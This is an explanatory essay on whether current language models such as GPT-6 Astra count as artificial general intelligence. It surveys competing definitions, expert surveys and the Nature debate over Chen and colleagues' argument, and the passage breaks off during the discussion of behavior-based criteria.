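# Whether current language models count as general intelligence, and how to test the claim that an AI matches the median human worker

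## The claim and the two questions inside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can reason and solve problems across many fields, as people can, unlike a chess program, which has a single use. Researchers have never agreed how broad or how capable a system must be to count as AGI, and for most of the term's history they were arguing about machines that nobody had built. On September 3, 2026, the debate turned to a commercial product when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (software trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker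 Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also pointed out that the term no longer carried contractual weight, as it once had in an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, but he did not settle on which. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted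 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Huang left out the hedges in a post replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. The post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips behind Astra and the 400,000 coming next. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang could still be right, but these financial ties are a reason to want evidence beyond Huang's word. The post was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again* (2026).

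A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, examined both statements. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he was using OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society seems to be right, because Brockman does not apply any definition to Astra in the remarks that reporters quoted, and OpenAI has more than one. Its charter says "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a different and more testable idea.

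The AGI Society then tried its own check, comparing Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

### Classification and comparison

"AGI has arrived" can answer either of two questions. The first is whether current language models have general intelligence at all. The second is whether a given system does what the median worker does, meaning the worker in the middle when a group of workers is ranked from worst to best. People switch between these questions within a sentence, but answering yes to one doesn't settle the other.

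Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that early language models were already general because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI on those grounds in 2023. Musser gives the argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* and adds that the first such models were barely articulate. Even if Agüera y Arcas is right about the classification, it does not follow that a 2023 model could do an office worker's job. Three years later Astra, a far stronger system, scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step business workflows.

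The pocket calculator, also Musser's example, is the opposite case. It is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations, and a calculator now does the core of that job faster and more accurately than the median human computer did. So for that occupation, the answer to the comparison question is yes or close to it, but nobody concludes that calculators have general intelligence.

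The two questions are probably connected for a single machine, since it would be perverse to call a machine narrow if it matched the median worker in every occupation. The connection is less clear for a bundle of several hundred separate programs, one for each job, which could do all the work without any of them being general. The AGI Society raises a real case of the same kind. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about Astra, the system Huang was praising, than about what OpenAI can build.

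### Where the term came from

The two questions have been combined since the earliest known use of the phrase, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about future weapons. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition includes both the classification question, whether a system can reason with general knowledge, and the comparison question, whether it can replace people.

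Gubrud's paper had little influence on the name's later spread. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel, who tells this story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's title changed gradually. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists the forthcoming book as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", but it came out in 2005 as "Artificial General Intelligence".

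The name appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to building champions at single games, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Goertzel also liked its echo of the "g factor", the statistical factor psychologists use to account for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But he never thought "general" could mean unlimited. Every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and Goertzel has defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree. People now often ignore that distinction. Agüera y Arcas complains, in Musser's article, that many people who say "AGI" now mean a system far above the human level.

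### The systems and the scores

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. A procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Developers then train the network further, rewarding useful replies and correct solutions to problems. The finished model writes its answer one fragment at a time.

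A model alone only produces output. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools. Suppose the job is to correct a customer's address in a database. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot, then outputs an action, such as a click at a certain spot. The software carries out the click and returns a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model signals that the job is finished.

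The software surrounding the model is called the harness. It feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds that limit. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to handle this by summarizing the earlier work, which could lose the reason a particular fix had failed. With Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Codex can instead keep notes and let the model search its earlier context windows. Changes like this can affect scores substantially. On one benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Any claim that a model can do something is therefore about the model and its harness together.

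A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI labels Astra's figure a partial score, so a half-finished task can still earn credit. An employer would usually care about the share of tasks Astra finished, which this figure doesn't measure.

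The 72.6% figure also doesn't measure how well people perform. OpenAI's main result tables compare Astra with five other models but not with humans. To compare a model with people, a tester needs a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions affect that score. Volunteers with ten minutes and no reference books will score lower than paid specialists with a day and their usual software.

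A percentile gives a position within such a group. Someone at the 90th percentile does better than about 90 of every 100 members, and the median is the 50th percentile. A percentile is different from the percentage of answers that are right. A score of 72.6% could fall at the 5th percentile if the tasks are easy for people, or at the 99th if they are hard. The percentile also depends on the group. If the median professional bookkeeper scores 60 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test, the same score might be near the top among all adults, most of whom have never kept accounts. "Better than the median human" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans, and OpenAI's charter doesn't specify them in its phrase "outperform humans".

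### How far the experts diverge

Experts disagreed about Astra. Goertzel used it and found that it did nothing he could not do alone, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. A comment in *Nature*, however, had argued in February 2026 that language models already qualify as general intelligence.

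Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Skeptics most often quote a figure from a March 2025 report by 24 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. The panel had also polled the wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025), and 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

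The respondents behind the 76% figure answered about a year and a half before Astra, and they were judging whether scaling up existing methods would work, not assessing a finished system. Someone could have answered "very unlikely", seen developers add new training methods, and accepted a later model as AGI without contradiction. The sample also leaned toward universities. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Respondents also chose which themes to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems (AAAI 2025, in the chapter on that theme), so the 76% may rest on far fewer than 475 opinions.

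A more recent poll had a much sharper question. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

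- It can outperform the professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The panelists did not forecast directly when such a system would exist. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it did. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80% and put the date at 2047. Because the dates are conditional, the overall chance is lower than they suggest: 80% of one half is 40%, so the expert figures imply very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. (Only roughly, since the median answers to two questions need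 not come from the same person.)

Much of the gap between Brockman's "I think we're there" and a date of 2050 could come from different definitions. The panel's milestone is an extremely demanding comparison with human workers. A system that equaled the median worker in every office job in the world would fail it, because the system would have to beat the 90th percentile. A system that beat the best professionals in every occupation but one would also fail. A panelist could consistently hold that current models have general intelligence, that they match the median worker in many jobs, and that this milestone is decades away.

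The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In the same survey, it forecast the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was close to the year-end forecast, with more than seven months to go. But one software benchmark cannot show how soon AI will outdo the best accountants or lawyers, and the panel's long-range dates may still be about right.

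## What "general intelligence" can mean

Brockman and Huang did not define AGI in September, though many definitions exist. Five of them cover most of what people now mean by the term. These five measure different things, so a system can do very well on one and fail another.

### Success in every computable environment

The most abstract of the five comes partly from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" to Goertzel. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distills experts' definitions of human intelligence into one idea, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". "Agent" here means anything that receives information and chooses actions, including a person, a dog or a chess program, and not only a language model with tools.

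To make this mathematical, they borrowed a setup from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. The setup uses rewards instead of instructions because a dog, for example, could not follow instructions. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

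An agent's universal intelligence is its expected success across all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into probabilities for its next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
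- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no short program.

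Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, when an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

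Nobody can compute Υ. Knowing K for certain would require ruling out every shorter program, including those still running that may never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter always presented Υ as a definition rather than a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes work on a practical test meant to approximate it.

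Under this definition, an agent's intelligence depends only on its results, not on its inner workings or its likeness to people. Legg and Hutter would accept an impossibly large look-up table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeded in enough environments. They rank the chess computer Deep Blue very low, below a crude program that merely records which actions have worked, because the crude program has some success in many simple environments and Deep Blue succeeds in only one.

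Most objections concern the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The most damaging objection is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote with Leike. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it, and the paper showed that this choice matters so much that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Changing the language makes little proportional difference to the length of a very long program, but it can make a large difference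 for the short programs that dominate the score.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet thinks high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he describes a program that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match for each new one. With enough stored data, the program could master any video game, but it would barely generalize.

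Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly this much:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures every term except skill by the length of the shortest program, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant and new information the system receives while practicing. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution missing from the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs. The full formula averages over possible courses of training, weights each task by its value to the evaluator, and averages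 over the tasks.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The system that needed 0.4 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The one that needed 0.9 scores 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5, although an employer could not tell their finished work apart. (Exact values are as impossible to compute as Υ, so any real test has to approximate them.)

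This definition gives no credit for knowledge itself. Legg and Hutter had asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but can do very little. By Chollet's measure, the child could well score higher. A language model, by contrast, has very broad skill but was trained on a vast amount of text. That text is arguably either the model's experience or, once training has ended, its priors, but the choice makes little difference to the result because relevant knowledge goes into the denominator either way.

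One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet would not necessarily disagree, because he offered his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency as useful for research, not as the one true account.

### Breadth and depth

"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), takes a more practical approach and rates a system separately on performance and generality. The performance levels, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, use human percentiles. "Emerging" is about the level of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Virtuoso" at least the 99th. "Superhuman" means better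 than everyone.

At each level, a system is either narrow or general. Deep Blue, for example, is a narrow Virtuoso. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the scheme rated the systems of about 2024 only as "Emerging". A general system must also handle metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, but it does not need a body, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, so a system can be a highly capable AGI even if a person directs its every step.

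The scheme doesn't account for how a system acquired its abilities or how much training they took. It is also less exact than the percentiles suggest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no procedure for changing the benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five levels of generality instead. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind itself proposes a different baseline, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On specialist tasks, this is a much lower bar than "skilled adults".

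### Matching one educated person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "a well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It divides cognition into ten areas based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Each area, such as reasoning, visual processing or long-term memory storage, counts for 10% of the score, and an AI must score 100% to qualify as AGI. Gary Marcus, one of Huang's critics, is a co-author.

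Hendrycks and colleagues use a single person as the standard, so they exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people, which no individual has. They also exclude physical skills and specialized professional know-how, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to prepare a company's tax return, like most well-educated adults. They warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

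Equal weights are debatable. An AI that fell short only in auditory processing, which includes keeping a musical beat, would miss AGI by the same margin as one that fell equally short only in reasoning.

### Doing most of the valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, ability matters only to the extent that it produces work someone would pay for, and how the system learned is irrelevant. The definition includes autonomy, which the Levels of AGI scheme treats separately, and does not exclude physical work.

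The charter leaves important words undefined. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" in company definitions could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, specifies how to count "most" in his "Economic Turing Test". An agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI, and the threshold is 50% of jobs weighted by money. (The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar employment test.) Microsoft and OpenAI privately agreed to tie AGI to $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents cited in *Pathways to AGI*, but that criterion would measure commercial success at least as much as intelligence.

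The standard can also change. Once machines do a task cheaply, its price falls, and it makes up less of the "economically valuable work" that remains. In 1940 people earned salaries for calculating by hand, work that has almost no market value now.

### Six hard cases

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see in cases they were mostly not written to cover. The savant is a person with one extraordinary talent, such as naming the weekday of any date, and serious difficulty with much else. The oracle answers questions very well but never acts. The committee is a large set of programs, each built for a single task. Legg and Hutter discuss a few similar cases, but most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions' wording, and some are arguable.

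| Case | Success in all environments | Learning efficiency | Competent AGI (Levels of AGI) | Well-educated adult | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low | None, as it never learns | No, narrow | No | No |
| Savant | Unknown, but the talent adds little | Low over most tasks | No, narrow | No | No |
| Person who cannot form new memories | Lower than before the injury | Low where learning takes days | Probably not | No, 90% at most | No |
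| Oracle | Low on its own | Depends on how it learned | Possible | Not if it retains nothing | No, lacks autonomy |
| Committee of specialists | Depends on how much it covers | Near zero | Not if its skills are fixed | Possible | Yes, if it covers enough work |
| Ordinary adult | Unknown | High | Probably not | Only if well educated | No |

All five definitions exclude the calculator, which is an easy case, but the savant is harder to classify. Someone who can instantly name the weekday for a given date but cannot manage money may still understand speech, recognize faces and learn the way home, which makes that person far more general than a calculator. Under a scheme with only two categories, both count as "narrow", which is a good reason to prefer degrees of generality, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do.

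Memory loss matters more for the argument about language models, which do not by themselves carry anything from one conversation to the next. The best-known human case is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still converse and reason, and he improved at some motor skills through practice he did not remember. Such a person would get at most 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, because long-term memory storage is one of the ten areas. Yet few people would conclude that Molaison had stopped being generally intelligent. It seems more natural to say that the surgery left his intelligence largely intact but removed an ability that nearly every job requires. If so, a model's lack of lasting memory is a strong reason to doubt that it can replace a worker, but only a weak reason to deny that it has general intelligence.

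Whether the oracle counts as general intelligence depends on what one includes in the system. An oracle alone takes no actions, so it doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. But a simple program could keep asking it what to do next and carry out the answers, without changing the oracle's knowledge. A harness turns a language model into an agent in roughly this way.

Tests may not detect that the committee lacks general intelligence. Legg and Hutter raised this worry about giving IQ tests to machines, since a bundle of algorithms for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies could score well and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities to make shortcuts harder, but ten good specialists, one for each area, could in principle still score 100%. Chollet's definition excludes the committee most firmly, because if developers write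 a new program for each new task, the developers are doing the learning.

People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, yet no individual meets the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Hardly anyone meets the "Competent AGI" standard of reaching the median of skilled adults on most skilled tasks. A good accountant, for example, usually can't weld well or speak Finnish. So a model can fall short of either standard without being less general than a person. A fixed committee that met the charter's standard would do something no person can, but it still couldn't learn a card game.

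### Whether any intelligence is general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued that general intelligence does not exist. He said human intelligence is highly specialized and seems general to people only because the problems they cannot handle do not occur to them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system must specialize to some degree, but he called the brain's architecture general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that a person with endless paper could compute anything but would be hopelessly inefficient at most of it.

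Chollet had set out much of the case for specialization in 2019. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. One method can therefore beat another only by suiting some problems better than others. The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because they do not weight all environments equally. Chollet then gives examples of how human thinking is specialized. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest point. They are excellent at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

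These examples support LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialized, but they do not show that the word "general" is useless. Chollet applies it to systems that can handle new tasks across the whole range of human experience, and reserves "universality" for anything beyond that range. Hassabis makes a similar distinction.

Hassabis's other argument is weaker. Given unlimited time and memory, very simple computers can also carry out any computation, so being able to do so in principle does not distinguish a brain from a programmable calculator. Legg and Hutter similarly note that solving a problem in the very long run may need little intelligence, since blind trial and error can eventually succeed. People stand out because they can learn a great many human tasks in a reasonable time. Both sides of the dispute could accept that, and it leaves open how much of that range a language model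 covers.

### What "human-level" leaves out

Some researchers would rather drop the word "intelligence" and measure breadth directly. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) separates three assumptions that people often hold together: that a good system should perform well on many tasks, that some fixed list of tasks captures what matters, and that success comes from a single underlying property. The paper defends only the first, which it calls generality.

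Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers designing robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second trains one for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The story shows that one can aim for breadth without the other two assumptions, but it is little evidence that this works better, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate the outcomes.

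They also argue, convincingly, that an average score is not enough, because two systems with the same average can behave very differently if one fails only at the hardest tasks and the other fails at trivial ones. So they plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of that curve. Taken literally, this definition can rate a much weaker system as more general. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has about 0.11. A measure of breadth therefore needs to be paired with a measure of capability, as in the Levels of AGI, and both depend on which tasks go into the average.

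Majumdar (2026) examines that dependence in *The Relativity of AGI* and argues that "human-level intelligence" names no formal property. People differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks on which to compare them. Even a representative person would be adapted to a particular way of life, not a model of generality. In Majumdar's framework, a claim that a system is AGI has a definite meaning only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. The system must then satisfy a list of conditions. One is that experience with some tasks improves its performance on new ones, which rules out a collection of unrelated skills like the committee.

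The proof that AGI is relative in this sense works for any system that does better at one task than at another. If the pass mark is between its two scores, the system passes when the task mix contains only the task it does better at and fails when the mix contains only the other.

Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can destroy AGI status, but the proof supports a weaker claim. If the standard allows failure on 5% of tasks, the proof has to replace more than 5% of the mix with a task the system fails. A system that almost never failed would still pass after a 1% change of this kind, but one that was already failing 4.9% of the time might not. A claim of AGI is therefore fragile mainly when the system has barely passed.

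Models can still be compared with people. Suppose someone claims that a model matches the median bookkeeper at small American firms on a random sample of a month's assignments, using the same software and at no greater cost. That claim would meet all of Majumdar's requirements except an agreed way to score the work. Someone who drew the sample from large banks instead could get the opposite result for the same model, and both results could be correct.

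## The argument that current models already qualify

In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig support their claim by comparing language models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC had far less speed and memory than today's machines, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions. This gave it a range of uses that predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer lacked, and it now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predict that people will come to see the language models of 2023 in the same way, as early models that were already general even though later ones would be better.

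This comparison separates generality from quality, so a machine could be general and still bad at everything. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defended a more demanding version in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment published in *Nature* that February. They argued that current models have enough depth as well as enough breadth. The four researchers are all at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a machine learning theorist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist.

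### The argument in five steps

Chen and colleagues wrote an essay, not a proof, but their reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence (ability far beyond any person's).
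3. People attribute general intelligence to one another because it best explains how they behave, and they should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models behave in ways that would be strong evidence of general intelligence in a person.
5. Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is the "Turing-test level", meaning basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that the best models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026, and that nobody should demand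 the third, because very few people reach it.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion is only probable even if every premise is true. A doctor reasons the same way when diagnosing the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms, and is sometimes wrong.

### Whether people have general intelligence

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the opposite view, which LeCun holds, as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks this assumption is the important step. In a reader comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Easwaran points out that Turing had an exact idea of universality for computation, since one universal machine can run the program of any other, but that it is much less clear Turing would have applied the idea to intelligence. A universal machine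 often runs another machine's program far more slowly than the original does, and that slowness could make it less intelligent.

The blog post *Turing cycles* raises the related worry that the question is a bad one, because a century of intelligence testing has encouraged people to treat intelligence as a single thing when human-level intelligence is closer to a mix of related abilities. The answer to the *Nature* comment's title question would then be yes in one sense and no in another.

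Chen has a good answer to the claim that nobody has general intelligence. Chen, whom Johnson quotes, says that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do. Even if nobody has it, the comparison holds, because the models have whatever people have instead. LeCun could accept that much. It is harder to answer the view that general intelligence is a bundle of abilities that happen to occur together in people. On that view, a machine could have half of the bundle, and then there may be no fact about whether it has "the same thing" as a person.

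### Breadth, depth and the charge of redefinition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one in Marcus's newsletter. In the longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term AGI. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, until some people began to equate AGI with high benchmark scores and others with economically useful work.

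The history only partly supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues. Gubrud's 1997 definition already mentioned industrial and military work, so the economic reading is as old as the phrase. They also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an authority, but it depends entirely on an agent's results, and they later criticize Chen and colleagues for relying on results. Showing that a definition has changed also doesn't show that the new one is worse.

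Their complaint about the content of the definition is stronger, because "breadth and depth" doesn't obviously include reliability or the ability to cope when conditions change. Chen and colleagues illustrate breadth with mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. A language model can attempt much of this in text. The list doesn't include remembering what happened last week or getting better at a job over a month.

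Chen and colleagues start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that a model has no body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for one anthropocentric. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, replies that this reasoning is in tension with their definition, which is itself based on what humans do. Another commenter, Will Conner, answers that Hawking had a body and goals of his own, and that the serious reason for requiring a body is that intelligence needs feedback from an environment.

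Software can now provide some of that feedback. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. This environment is narrower than a kitchen, but it weakens the objection that models never find out what their actions do.

Chen and colleagues also have replies to three complaints about how models learn, err and use resources:

- **Models need far more examples than children do.** They answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. That is true of chess. But if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, one would expect the fast learner to be better at it after a week, so learning speed does affect how many tasks a system can handle.
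- **Models state falsehoods confidently.** They answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. A commenter on Daily Nous objects that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer may be weak, while a model's errors are unpredictable. If so, the problem is less the number of errors than that nobody knows which answers to check.
- **Models have resources that no person has.** Chen and colleagues think it unfair to expect a model to equal the best specialists in every field, since no person does. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), replies that a person with the same memory and access to data probably would. This suggests that models use their resources poorly, but it doesn't show that their abilities are narrow.

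### From behavior to intelligence

The third premise has attracted the most philosophical criticism. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, revived an old counterexample on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could contain a good reply to every possible typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of good output. Maudlin adds that people know more about one another than their output. They know that other people have human brains and grew up, which he counts as relevant evidence, not bias.

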